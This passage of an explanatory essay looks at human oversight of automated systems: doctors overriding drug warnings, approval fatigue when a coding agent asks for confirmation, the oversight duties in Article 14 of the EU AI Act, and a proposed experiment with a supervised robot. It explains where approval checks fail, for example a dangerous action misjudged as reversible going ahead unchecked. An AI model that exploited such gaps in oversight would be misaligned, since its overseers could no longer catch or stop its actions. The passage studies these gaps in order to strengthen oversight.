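People may also approve requests without checking them. A comparable case is hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors about dangerous drugs or doses but lets them continue. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those decisions may have been right, since many warnings were irrelevant to the patient. But doctors who usually have good reason to dismiss warnings may also dismiss an important one.

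Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and one request is dangerous. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the user will spend 33 minutes a day on checks and nearly always find nothing wrong. People tend to become complacent in conditions like these. If the agent asks only about the ten irreversible actions, proper checks take just over three minutes. The dangerous request, if it is among them, is now one in ten, and the research on road hazards suggests that people would be more likely to spot it. However, a dangerous action that the designer wrongly considered reversible would go ahead without a check.

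### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many used in hiring and in running critical infrastructure. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

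The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not specify how much time an overseer should have. The Uber operator could override the car at any moment, but the alert gave her only 0.2 seconds to do so. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if instructions do not prevent the bias. A developer could produce better evidence by testing whether overseers catch rare failures after hours of normal operation.

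The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle laws.

### An experiment with a deadline

Researchers could compare the remedies fairly by having people supervise a simulated search robot in several hour-long sessions while handling radio messages. All participants would start with the same false belief, that the robot makes detours because it plans badly. Different groups would receive an explanation beforehand, an alert, a request for confirmation, a review after each session, or no help.

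Most of the time, nothing would go wrong. Occasionally, a crew would head for a blocked corridor, and the commander would have 5, 30 or 120 seconds to stop it. The researchers would mainly measure how long before or after the deadline the commander acted. Immediately afterwards, they would ask the commander why the robot had behaved as it did, because a commander might stop the crew in time and still think the robot had planned badly.

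The robot's report should be wrong in some trials, and no intervention should be needed in others. The researchers could then count careless approvals and needless interventions as well as the harm prevented. They should also compare the first session with the last, because a request for confirmation might work well at first but fail once people get used to approving it.
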